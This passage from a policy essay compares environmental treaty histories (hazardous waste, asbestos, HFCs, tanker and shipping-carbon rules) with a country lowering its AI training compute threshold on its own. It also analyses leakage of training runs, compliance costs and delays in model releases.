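The study did find limited evidence that poorer countries that ratified slowed their imports of the most toxic waste. It found no overall sign that exporters had rerouted waste through countries outside the ban. But customs codes only roughly match what the bans covered. A crushed car counts as scrap metal whether or not it still contains oil, though it may be hazardous under the Convention only if it does. A real fall in hazardous exports could therefore be hard to see in such data.

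Export and import bans also failed to prevent one of the worst known cases of dumping. In August 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura, unloaded toxic waste in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, after trying to dispose of it in Amsterdam. Contractors dumped the waste around the city, and tens of thousands of people sought medical care. EU law prohibited the export, and Ivory Coast had joined the Bamako Convention, which bans hazardous waste imports. A Dutch court fined Trafigura one million euros in 2010.

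Yang (2020), in *Trade for the Environment*, also concludes that trade restrictions under the Basel Convention have not curbed the movement of hazardous waste. Yang argues that this is because the trade does not run only from rich countries to poor ones. Rich countries import large amounts because they have specialised treatment plants, and newly industrialising countries want the metals in the waste.

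Yang also describes how dealers sent their cargoes elsewhere in Asia after China, the largest importer of recyclable waste, announced in 2017 that it would ban 24 kinds of solid waste. Thailand, India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam then restricted imports or cracked down on trafficking. Here the leakage led other countries to tighten as well, though each did so to protect itself and not because a treaty required it.

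The Basel ban took effect in 2019, long after the EU had adopted its own. It binds only the parties that have consented to it, as the secretariat explains in the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*. An OECD country that has not consented has no duty under the amendment to stop its exports, and the United States has never joined the Convention.

The parties moved much faster on plastic waste. Norway proposed controls in 2018, the conference adopted them in May 2019, and they took effect at the start of 2021. Shipping most plastic waste that is dirty or hard to recycle now requires the importing country's consent. A big reason for the speed was that Norway's proposal changed only the annexes. Changes to the annexes don't need ratification, unlike the export ban, which changed the main text. A compute threshold in an annex would have the same advantage.

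The EU has since gone further than the plastic controls require. Since 21 May 2026, all exports of plastic waste from the EU have needed the importing country's consent, according to the European Commission's *EU’s new Waste Shipment Regulation and DIWASS digital platform go live* (2026). A ban on all plastic waste exports to non-OECD countries took effect on 21 November 2026, as reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Ausfuhrstopp für Plastikmüll aus der EU in viele Länder* (2026). Those countries can ask to receive EU plastic waste again from 21 May 2029 at the earliest, if they meet strict standards, according to a European Parliament summary. From May 2027 the EU will generally stop sending any waste outside the OECD, except non-hazardous waste that the importing country wants and can treat properly.

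It is too early to measure the effect of the new ban. The EU exports between 1 and 1.5 million tonnes of plastic waste a year, about half of it to OECD countries. In 2025 the largest amounts went to Turkey (510,000 tonnes), Malaysia (276,000) and Indonesia (215,000), according to VietnamPlus' *EU chính thức cấm xuất khẩu rác thải nhựa*. The ban stops exports to Malaysia and Indonesia, which are outside the OECD. Environmental groups expect more waste to go to Turkey, which is a member.

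Trade had already moved in that direction after the 2021 controls. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits after Basel Convention* compared plastic waste trade among 21 countries in 2019–2020 and 2021–2022. The share traded among the EU and other OECD countries in the sample rose by 12 percentage points to 71%, which the study estimated had modest climate and energy benefits. Such a shift counts as leakage only if the new destination handles the waste badly.

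### Chrysotile asbestos

Nearly all asbestos mined today is chrysotile, or white asbestos. It causes cancer, and builders in some countries use it in cement roofing. Since 2006, a few governments have blocked its listing under the Rotterdam Convention.

Listing chrysotile in Annex III of that convention would require each party to state whether it accepts imports, and exporting parties to respect the answer, but it would not ban chrysotile. The Convention's expert committee recommended the listing. Under Article 22, however, the conference can add a chemical to the annex only by consensus, with no fallback vote like the one in the Basel Convention. A single country that sells asbestos can therefore block the listing.

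Canada was one of the main objectors in the early years, when it still mined chrysotile for export. Its last mines stopped production in 2011, and the government announced in 2012 that it would no longer oppose listing chrysotile. By then Russia, the largest producer, had joined the Convention. At the next conference, in 2013, Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe and others objected, so chrysotile was still not listed. In spring 2025 the parties met in Geneva and listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and fenthion, but again failed to agree on chrysotile.

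The Convention does list the other five forms of asbestos. Producers had largely abandoned those forms before the parties listed them, so there was little trade left to defend.

More than 60 countries have banned asbestos under their own laws. EU members had to do so by 2005, with a small industrial exemption. Australia's ban took effect at the end of 2003 and Canada's at the end of 2018. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, allowing several years to phase out some of them. Article 15(4) of the Rotterdam Convention confirms that parties may adopt such bans, but they hardly needed it, because the Convention did not regulate chrysotile and France's earlier ban had survived Canada's challenge at the WTO.

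The US Geological Survey estimates that world asbestos production peaked at about 4.8 million tonnes in 1977, then fell to a little over 2 million in the mid-2000s and about 1.3 million in 2023. Russia mines roughly half of today's total, and Kazakhstan, China and Brazil produce most of the rest. Because total production fell, the national bans did not simply push the same tonnage into other markets. But the decline began long before most of the bans, as lawsuits and public fear of cancer drove buyers away.

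Countries that have not banned asbestos still trade it. India is the largest importer, and its use grew in the 2000s while Europe's disappeared. A country with a ban may also keep exporting asbestos. Brazil's Supreme Court prohibited asbestos in 2017, but in 2019 the state of Goiás passed a law that let a mine there produce for export.

This trade helps explain why the bans have not ended the treaty deadlock. Once a country has closed its market, it can no longer threaten Russian producers with doing so. The producers still sell to countries without bans, and those sales give Russia and Kazakhstan a reason to keep objecting.

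The parties can get around the consensus rule by amending the main text of the Convention, which they can do by a three-fourths vote if they fail to reach consensus, although the change then needs ratification. In 2023 Australia, Mali and Switzerland proposed a new annex for chemicals that a few governments had blocked. A three-fourths majority could have added chemicals to this annex, but the parties did not adopt the proposal that year.

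### HFC refrigerants

When the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal that year. India, China, Brazil and several Gulf states resisted. They argued that a treaty on the ozone layer should not cover gases that do not harm it, and that the climate treaties already dealt with HFCs. Hot countries also worried about the cost and performance of substitutes.

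If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment to the Protocol. In practice the parties always worked by consensus, and for six years the opponents blocked even the creation of a formal negotiating group.

The EU restricted HFCs under its ordinary power to make environmental law. It did not need the stricter-measures clause in Article 2(11), because the Protocol did not yet cover HFCs. A 2014 regulation set quotas on HFCs from 2015 and required supply in 2030 to be 79% below the 2009–2012 average, measured by warming effect. It also banned HFCs in certain new products.

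The United States followed in 2015 with rules against particular HFCs in uses such as car air conditioning and supermarket refrigeration. The rules relied on a section of the Clean Air Act about replacing ozone-depleting substances. In 2017 a federal appeals court partly struck them down because HFCs are not ozone-depleting substances. Congress did not pass a clear mandate for an 85% phasedown until 2020. A country's own courts may undo a measure that its government adopts alone under an old statute, and they could do the same to an AI compute threshold based on a general security or trade law.

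Scarcity raised the prices of some common HFCs in the EU several-fold in 2017 and 2018, which encouraged firms to switch to other refrigerants and smugglers to bring in HFCs from outside. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that HFCs equal to about 16% of the EU quota entered the EU outside the quota system in 2018. HFCs are easy to hide in ordinary-looking cylinders, so the quotas were harder to enforce at the border than on registered importers.

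Meanwhile, the negotiations had started to make progress. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on an HFC phasedown, and the parties opened formal talks in 2015. They adopted the Kigali Amendment by consensus in October 2016, seven years after the first proposals. It entered into force in January 2019 because the parties had required only 20 ratifications.

The parties made large concessions to the reluctant countries in return. Rich countries had to begin cutting in 2019, but China and most developing countries could wait until 2024 to freeze their use, and India and several Gulf states until 2028. There are exemptions for very hot countries, and the Protocol's fund helps developing countries pay for new equipment. Shortly before the final meeting, governments and foundations pledged an extra $80 million for countries that acted early. These concessions make it hard to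 isolate the effect of the EU's quotas.

The chemical industry was divided, but some of its largest firms had reason to want a treaty. Honeywell and DuPont held patents on a replacement for the main HFC in car air conditioning, so a worldwide limit would open a much larger market to them than the EU alone. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* describes a similar pattern with the original ozone rules, when firms that had first lobbied against the Montreal Protocol developed profitable substitutes and by the early 1990s were pressing for tighter limits.

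### Shipping: from tanker hulls to carbon

The same organisation, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), handled both the tanker rules and the carbon dispute in shipping. It followed national action on tankers within about two years, but has postponed its decision on carbon twice.

A double-hulled tanker has a second steel skin, so a collision or grounding is less likely to spill its oil. In 1973 and 1978 the United States asked conferences on MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, to require double bottoms on new tankers. Other governments refused because they thought the cost too high. The voting rule itself was not especially demanding. A two-thirds majority can amend MARPOL's technical annexes, and the change takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object.

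In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required double hulls on new tankers using American ports and phased out most single-hull tankers by 2010. The law relied on a country's power to set conditions for entry to its ports.

The IMO adopted its own double-hull requirement in March 1992, but its timetable would have let some single-hull tankers sail until about 2026. After the *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, European governments threatened to set earlier dates themselves, and in 2001 the IMO brought the final date forward to 2015.

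The *Prestige* then broke up off north-west Spain in November 2002. This time the EU acted first. From October 2003 it banned single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports, and it set 2010 as the end of the phase-out. The IMO adopted a similar timetable in December 2003 but let governments grant some exceptions. France and Spain had also ordered single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil away from their coasts. Those orders were much more doubtful under the law of the sea than a rule for ports.

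The American and European rules risked sending the oldest tankers to countries with weaker rules. In December 2007 a drifting barge holed the *Hebei Spirit*, a single-hull tanker anchored off South Korea, and more than 10,000 tonnes of oil spilled. The accident shows that some countries still faced a risk that American and European ports had refused to accept, though a single case can't show how many tankers the rules diverted.

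The current dispute is about the IMO's Net-Zero Framework. Ships would have to lower the greenhouse gas intensity of their fuel each year, and owners who missed the targets would buy "remedial units". A fund would use the money to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. Governments approved the text in April 2025 and planned to adopt it that October. Adoption required a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.

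Countries never voted on the shipping emissions framework. *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the United States threatened the framework's supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, and that Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year postponement. The motion to postpone passed by 57 votes to 49. It needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the framework would have required two-thirds of the vote.

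The framework survived unchanged at the next regular session, in spring 2026. The US government had asked the IMO to stop considering it. According to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), a group that included Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates insisted that any framework should rest on consensus. Requiring consensus would give each of them a veto, which they don't have under the treaty.

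In early December 2026 the IMO again ended its talks without adopting the framework. Delegates approved a weaker outline as the likely basis for further negotiation, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The original framework has two tiers of targets, with different charges for each. The outline starts with a single path that later splits in two, but it doesn't specify the date of the split or the new targets.

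The outline also includes a proposal from a group of oil producers and other countries to let a shipowner that missed its target invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into a fund. The investments could earn a return, so an owner might profit from missing the target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that no one really knew how the option would work.

If governments keep the outline, they could approve a full text in April 2027 and adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. A carbon price would then start in 2029 at the earliest, as The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports. Tonga has already objected to parts of the outline, and Tuvalu may take the matter to international courts.

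Since January 2024, the EU has required large ships to buy allowances for their carbon emissions under its Emissions Trading System. The requirement covers all emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of those on voyages between the EU and elsewhere. It applied to 40% of covered emissions in the first year, 70% in the second and all of them from 2026. The legal basis is again port entry, regardless of the ship's flag.

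The EU charge's effect on trade routes is still uncertain, because companies surrendered their first allowances only in September 2025. The drafters expected some avoidance. A container ship from Asia could stop in Morocco or Egypt on its way to Spain, so that the charge applied only to the short final leg. EU law therefore doesn't count a container ship's stop at certain nearby transhipment ports, including Tanger Med and East Port Said, as the start of a voyage.

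The EU also tied its rule to the international talks. If the IMO adopts a global carbon price, the Commission must review the EU charge. If the IMO has not done so by 2028, the Commission must examine whether to charge for more than half the emissions on voyages between the EU and other countries. A country that lowers its compute threshold could similarly set a date for further tightening and promise to reconsider if the treaty becomes as strict.

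So far this has not produced an agreement. Shipowners prefer one global rule to several regional ones. Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026) reports that nine international shipping associations jointly asked for a global rule before the latest talks. But much of the opposition comes from the governments of oil-exporting countries, and the EU charge gives them no reason to want a worldwide charge. The EU is not fully united either. Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Malta, which have large shipping interests, called for cost-effective and commercially practical measures.

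### What separates the treaties that followed from those that did not?

| Case | What held up the treaty | Who tightened first | Substitutes | Main industry position | Did the treaty follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste exports | Ratification and a disputed count | EU, from 1998; African importers | Treatment at home, often dearer | Exporters and some recyclers opposed | Yes, after 24 years, for parties that consented |
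| Chrysotile asbestos | Consensus, with no fallback vote | More than 60 countries | Available for nearly all uses | Remaining producers opposed | No, after 19 years |
| HFCs | Consensus in practice | EU in 2014, US in 2015 | Available, some under patent | Divided, with large makers in favour | Yes, after 7 years |
| Single-hull tankers | Too little support, then slow timetables | US in 1990, EU in 2003 | Double hulls, a proven design | Owners worried about cost | Yes, each time within about 2 years |
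| Greenhouse gases from ships | Two-thirds vote, postponed by a simple majority | EU, from 2024 | Cleaner fuels, scarce and expensive | Shipowners want one rule; oil exporters object | Not by December 2026 |

The years in the last column are counted from the adoption of the waste ban, the first attempt to list chrysotile, the first HFC proposals, and the adoption of the US or EU tanker rule.

The voting rule explains the asbestos case better than it explains the other cases. If the Rotterdam Convention had allowed listing by a three-fourths vote, chrysotile would probably have been listed years ago. But the HFC talks succeeded even though the parties decided by consensus in practice, and the shipping framework stalled even though its rules allow a vote. A majority rule helps only if governments are willing to use it against powerful opponents.

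A large market does not guarantee influence over a treaty. The EU is a huge market for shipping, yet its carbon charge has not changed the IMO's position. The American and European tanker rules had more influence because shipowners could respond by building double-hulled ships and using them everywhere. Owners who had paid for these ships had little reason to protect competitors with single-hulled ones. HFC manufacturers could likewise sell a replacement. A Russian asbestos mine has no safer version of its product to sell, so a foreign ban ends its sales in that country.

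The two forms of a compute threshold, a limit on market access and a territorial cap, differ in the same way. If a large country refused models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, foreign developers could train a smaller model for that market. They might then prefer other countries to adopt the same limit, but only if the smaller model sold well. A territorial cap is more like the EU's ban on waste exports, because it changes what happens under the country's own control. Foreign developers would have no new product that gave them a reason to want the limit elsewhere.

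Substitutes mattered in every case where the treaty moved quickly, but they were not enough on their own. Asbestos-free cement is widely available, yet the asbestos listing remains blocked. A revision's chances depend more on whether the governments that can block it have firms that would gain from it. By 2016, some of the world's largest chemical companies stood to gain from a limit on HFCs, whereas Russia and Kazakhstan have asbestos mines that would lose from a listing.

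The position of the United States explains the five cases about as well, and more simply. Treaties progressed within a few years when the United States was among the countries that had tightened their rules, as with tankers and HFCs. They progressed slowly or not at all when it opposed the change or stayed out of it. A small country that lowers its compute threshold alone should not expect the kind of response that followed the Oil Pollution Act.

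The order of events also doesn't show that unilateral action caused the revision. The *Exxon Valdez*, *Erika* and *Prestige* oil spills alarmed governments at the IMO as well as those in Washington and Brussels, and the IMO might have tightened its rules even if no country had acted alone. The likely causes of the HFC amendment include money, later deadlines for hot countries and the agreement between Obama and Xi. The EU banned most hazardous waste exports more than twenty years before Croatia ratified the Basel amendment, and that long gap weakens the case that one led to the other.

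These five disputes are also a very small sample, and all are famous. A fair test would include treaties that members revised without any country acting first, and countries that tightened their rules without anyone noticing. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, mentioned earlier, comes closest to a broader test. It found that, among 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015, those with more trade restrictions later had more amendments and gained more members. This fits the idea that market restrictions give firms and governments an interest in wider rules. But the study counted restrictions that the parties had agreed to put in the treaty, whereas a country in a deadlock has to impose its own.

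## What does a lower threshold cost the country that adopts it?

If a country caps AI training on its own, developers may move their training runs abroad, so the country loses the work while much of the training continues. Waste dealers responded in a similar way when China stopped importing several kinds of waste, sending their cargoes to other Asian countries. Leakage measures this shift as the rise in the restricted activity abroad divided by the fall at home.

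### Leakage in training runs

Suppose a country caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP when four of its developers have each planned a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Three developers move their runs abroad and the fourth cancels. Restricted training falls by 2 × 10^26 FLOP at home (4 × 5 × 10^25) and rises by 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP abroad (3 × 5 × 10^25).

Leakage = (1.5 × 10^26) / (2 × 10^26) = 75%

The country has given up four runs to remove one from the world.

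Leakage can exceed 100%. If the three developers found cheaper power abroad and enlarged their runs to 7 × 10^25 each, training abroad would rise by 2.1 × 10^26 and leakage would be 105%.

Under a market-access rule, moving a run abroad no longer helps the developer. Suppose the country doesn't restrict training but bans the sale of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can shrink its run to 10^25 FLOP and keep its local customers, or train the larger model as planned and sell it only abroad. If two of the four developers each cut their runs by 4 × 10^25 FLOP, training at home falls by 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with zero leakage because no runs move abroad.

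The sales ban also applies to foreign developers. If one cuts a training run from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 so it can keep selling in the country, training abroad falls by 4 × 10^25 and leakage becomes −50%.

But developers will shrink a model only for a market large enough to justify it. If the country is small, all of them may train the larger models and withhold them there. Training then doesn't fall anywhere, and the formula would divide by zero. The country has restricted the use of large models, so leakage has to be measured in use. Suppose local firms had been spending $100 million a year on the banned models and now do $20 million of that work through their foreign offices. Leakage is 20%, and the firms have lost the other $80 million worth of use.

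### Costs of a cap and costs of a trigger

A country that adopts a cap loses the larger training runs, the data-centre investment behind them and perhaps the researchers who want to work on the largest models. An oversight trigger at the same threshold lets those runs go ahead, so the burden is mostly compliance and delay.

| Cost | Cap | Oversight trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training and data-centre investment | Lost for runs above the cap | Lost only if the duties cost more than moving |
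| Compliance | Low, since developers only show that runs stay below the cap | The main direct cost |
| Delayed or withheld models | Only if the cap covers models offered in the country | Possible if the trigger covers models offered in the country |
| Research capacity | Lost for work that needs large runs | Mostly kept |
| Strategic position | Weaker, if the country hosts leading developers | Little changed, unless approval is slow |

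A threshold that triggers a review can act as a cap if the regulator takes a year to approve each run. The effect on research also depends on the form of the rule. A cap that applies only to training inside the country lets a university there study large foreign models, but a cap on market access could keep those models from the safety researchers who most need to test them. A government could avoid this by exempting research.

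### What pollution rules did to competitiveness

Economists have studied a similar worry about environmental law since the 1970s. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict rules raise firms' costs and gradually push dirty production to places with lax rules. The Porter hypothesis predicts that strict rules make firms innovate, sometimes enough to cover the cost of complying.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed studies of the effects of stricter environmental rules and found that they can reduce trade, employment, plant openings and productivity in the short run, especially in polluting and energy-intensive industries. These effects were small relative to general trends in production.

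An earlier study by the same two economists found a small effect on trade. It covered 42 countries and 62 manufacturing sectors from 1996 to 2011, using energy prices as a stand-in for carbon prices. When the price gap between two trading partners widened by 10%, imports rose by 0.2%. Research on American industry from 1977 to 1986 found a stronger link, with net imports rising 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada for each 1% rise in pollution-control costs.

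Deciding where to build a plant is closer to deciding where to train a model, and the measured effect of regulation depends on how far apart the sites are. The US Clean Air Act puts stricter rules on counties with dirty air. In New York State between 1980 and 1990, a strictly regulated county attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than a county with cleaner air. But a comparison of whole states found that stricter regulation had no systematic effect on where manufacturers built new plants. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that regulation matters more between neighbouring counties because they offer much the same workers, roads and customers. A developer choosing between two countries with similar power prices and the same chips is more like the New York manufacturers.

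One study of American plants estimated that strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, or 3.4% of manufacturing employment and less than 0.5% of all employment. Some of those jobs probably moved to other American counties, which would make the national loss smaller. When training runs move to a neighbouring country, no gain elsewhere at home offsets the loss.

The review also warns that an average across all industries understates the effect on "footloose" ones, which can move easily. The average includes heavy industry, where large plants and high transport costs keep firms where they are.

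### Modelled and observed carbon leakage

Carbon markets provide a more recent test. The EU's Emissions Trading System has required power stations and factories to hold emissions permits since 2005. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) combined research on this and similar markets. In 25 modelling studies, predicted leakage averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%.

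Studies of what firms actually did found less leakage. Three studies of international trade, with 13 estimates, showed no significant effect when pooled. Nor did four studies of whether companies shift emissions to their own sites outside the regulated area. One study of this kind, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021), used data from 2007 to 2014 on where multinationals produced their emissions and, according to Chen and colleagues, found no significant shift out of the EU.

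The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* estimates that emissions within the system fell by 10% between 2005 and 2012, and finds that the system's economic effects were insignificant or positive.

The exception was investment. Chen and colleagues found, from 25 estimates in four studies, that new investment shifted significantly away from regulated areas. The shift was stronger in industries that can relocate easily and in those with less capital tied up in plants. China's pilot carbon markets had this effect even though the average price was only about $5 a tonne. In Germany the effect seems to have been narrow. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* reports on research that used the central bank's confidential investment records and found that the carbon market did not cause the vast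 majority of regulated German companies with foreign operations to invest more outside the EU.

There are reasons to doubt the findings of little carbon leakage. The EU gave vulnerable industries free permits for years, so many firms hardly felt the carbon price. *The Impact of the EU Emissions Trading System on Competitiveness* finds no evidence of significant leakage but cautions that most of the data end in 2012 and that few researchers had looked at long-term investment. An analysis in *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border*, published in World Commerce Review, compared changes over time across sectors and regions and found that high-emission activity had increased outside the EU.

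Carbon markets are also a better guide to a threshold that triggers oversight than to one that caps compute. A steelmaker can buy expensive permits and carry on, and a developer can pay for a safety test and carry on, but a developer can't pay to exceed a cap. I therefore expect a cap would cause more leakage than the carbon studies found, though we can't estimate how much more from those studies.

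Leakage falls when more countries take part. In the modelling studies, covering another 10% of world emissions lowered it by nearly 5 percentage points. In one of them, leakage through lost competitiveness dropped from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort.

### How easily can a training run move?

AI training looks like a footloose industry, meaning one that can relocate easily. A developer can send its code and data to a rented data centre abroad and download the finished model, whereas a steelmaker would have to build a new plant and ship the steel back. The main constraint on moving AI training is the supply of computers.

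The lower a country sets its cap, the more it restricts training runs that could easily move abroad. Based on the figures in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 10,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in about two months. Such a cluster draws roughly 10 megawatts, and many countries could host one. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 200,000 chips and 200 megawatts to finish in the same time. Few sites are that big, and their owners may have promised the capacity to someone else.

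Power and local politics limit where developers can build new sites. According to a September 2026 opinion piece in The Brussels Times, local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 American data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, but American export controls restrict its supply of advanced chips. A developer leaving Europe could therefore find that neither country offers both chips and spare power.

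Having staff in a country does less to keep training there than it seems, because engineers can run a foreign cluster from their desks. A country that caps training only within its territory might therefore lose the data centre but keep most of the research jobs. If the government then forbade its residents to direct large runs abroad, less training might move overseas, but the engineers would have a reason to leave too.

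In the first year of a cap, developers could move only as many runs as foreign data centres had room for. Over several years, they could build new data centres abroad. The country would then lose mainly new investment, as happened with carbon. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so data-centre owners choose where to put replacements more often than steelmakers choose a site. The example assumes that three runs in four move abroad, but the real share would depend on spare capacity there in the year the cap took effect.

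### Compliance costs in Europe and California

The most detailed estimate of what an AI trigger costs is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. It came out before the EU had settled the text of the AI Act, and it estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version then under discussion. That version, a European Parliament draft, required outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The analysis assumed that each model would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, and that the model would fail its first external evaluation.

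| Training compute, in FLOP | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Compliance costs almost the same in euros for a small model as for a large one, because both need much the same documents. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP therefore brings in developers for whom the burden is proportionally about three times as heavy. It also increases the number of developers covered. In late 2023, The Future Society counted two companies with models above 10^25 FLOP, one of them unconfirmed, and six with models above 10^24.

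The percentages look small partly because the investment figures include a high estimate for salaries. The Future Society assumed that every developer pays about €41 million a year in salaries, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A small company training at 10^24 FLOP would pay its staff far less in total. The compliance cost is about 4% of the cost of hardware and energy alone.

The estimate also counts the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier text of California's frontier AI bill, puts the cost of a single run of 10^26 FLOP in the high tens of millions of dollars. The Future Society's €1.41 million is about 2% of that, many times its published 0.07% but still too little to drive a large developer abroad.

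Compliance estimates can be badly wrong, however. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an experiment in which chatbots played compliance officers. Two of them estimated that a risk assessment under a California privacy rule would take 400 to 580 hours in the first year, while the official estimate was 120. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even if The Future Society's figures were also too low by a factor of five, compliance would cost about 2% of its investment figure at 10^25 FLOP and less than 7% at 10^24.

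No comparable estimate is known for SB 53, the California law that followed from that bill. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue over $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a company-wide safety framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, this covers about five to eight companies. Brookings also claims that no current model reaches the threshold, but *SB 53 FAQs* says OpenAI and xAI have exceeded it.

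Late changes made the law cheaper to comply with. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they included a lighter transparency report for developers below the revenue limit and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that thresholds spare smaller developers. A government that lowers its compute threshold starts to lose that advantage. Adding a revenue test like California's could preserve some of it, but a small company with a dangerous model would then face lighter duties.

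Penalties in Europe are much higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about 300 times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of complying at 10^25 FLOP. A company unsure how the Commission will interpret a rule may also delay releasing its model, and no compliance estimate includes that delay.

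### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies often blame EU law when a new AI product is late in Europe. Euronews (2026) lists the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and data protection rules as the usual explanations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, checked such claims against release dates. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

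In the EU, 11% of releases came later than in the United States or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Another nine had a different main cause, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. That is mildly encouraging for a government considering an oversight trigger, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

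The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks the EU saw more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A government adopting a lower compute threshold could reduce such delays by publishing its counting method and tests well before the threshold takes effect.

Most of the delays also did limited harm. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but developers there could use the model through its API from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late in either market. US export controls caused a larger interruption that year, leading Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of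 its more powerful Mythos. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation is.

The GovAI figures group models released a week late together with models never released. They also don't cover a cap on sales, which would withhold every model above the threshold for as long as the cap lasted.

### A lost lead or a negligible cost?

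People who fear that a unilateral limit would give rivals the lead are usually thinking of a cap or a general slowdown. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, share this fear. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the cautious stop, they write, "other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence". The United States would also lose its lead under their treaty, but they accept this because the treaty would bind China too.

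The opinion piece in The Brussels Times calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories a "unilateral handicap". It cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The American share of the text processed there fell from around 70% to nearer 30% in a year, as cheap Chinese models took over. Input that costs $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $0.14 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, but these figures are some evidence that many customers would not wait for a developer held back by its own government.

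The same writer also criticizes rules that do not regulate training. The writer argues that Europe regulates products it does not make, and that without leverage its rules are "a customs regime for other people's technology".

The Future Society argued the opposite in 2023, calling compliance costs "negligible". It recommended binding requirements from 10^24 FLOP, stricter than those being negotiated, and had "great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. It also cited warnings that a lack of guarantees about how models behave could undermine trust in the European single market and hold back businesses that build on those models. A hospital software company, for example, may be more willing to use a tested model. This is close to the Porter hypothesis, since a country whose models are reliably tested might sell more of them. But The Future Society measured only compliance costs,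 and its claim about trust remains a prediction.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because The Future Society estimated the cost of a threshold that triggers testing, while Scher and colleagues described a cap on compute. A developer can pay a million euros and stay at the frontier, but it can't stay there if a law limits it to a fifth of the compute its rivals use, unless its algorithms are about five times as efficient. The strategic objection is therefore strong against a cap in a leading country but weak against a testing trigger, as long as the testing doesn't take months.

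### Countries that host frontier training and countries that do not

A low cap would expose the United States to all five costs. Its companies would lose training runs and the data centres built for them, and its six-month lead over China would start to shrink as soon as the cap took effect.

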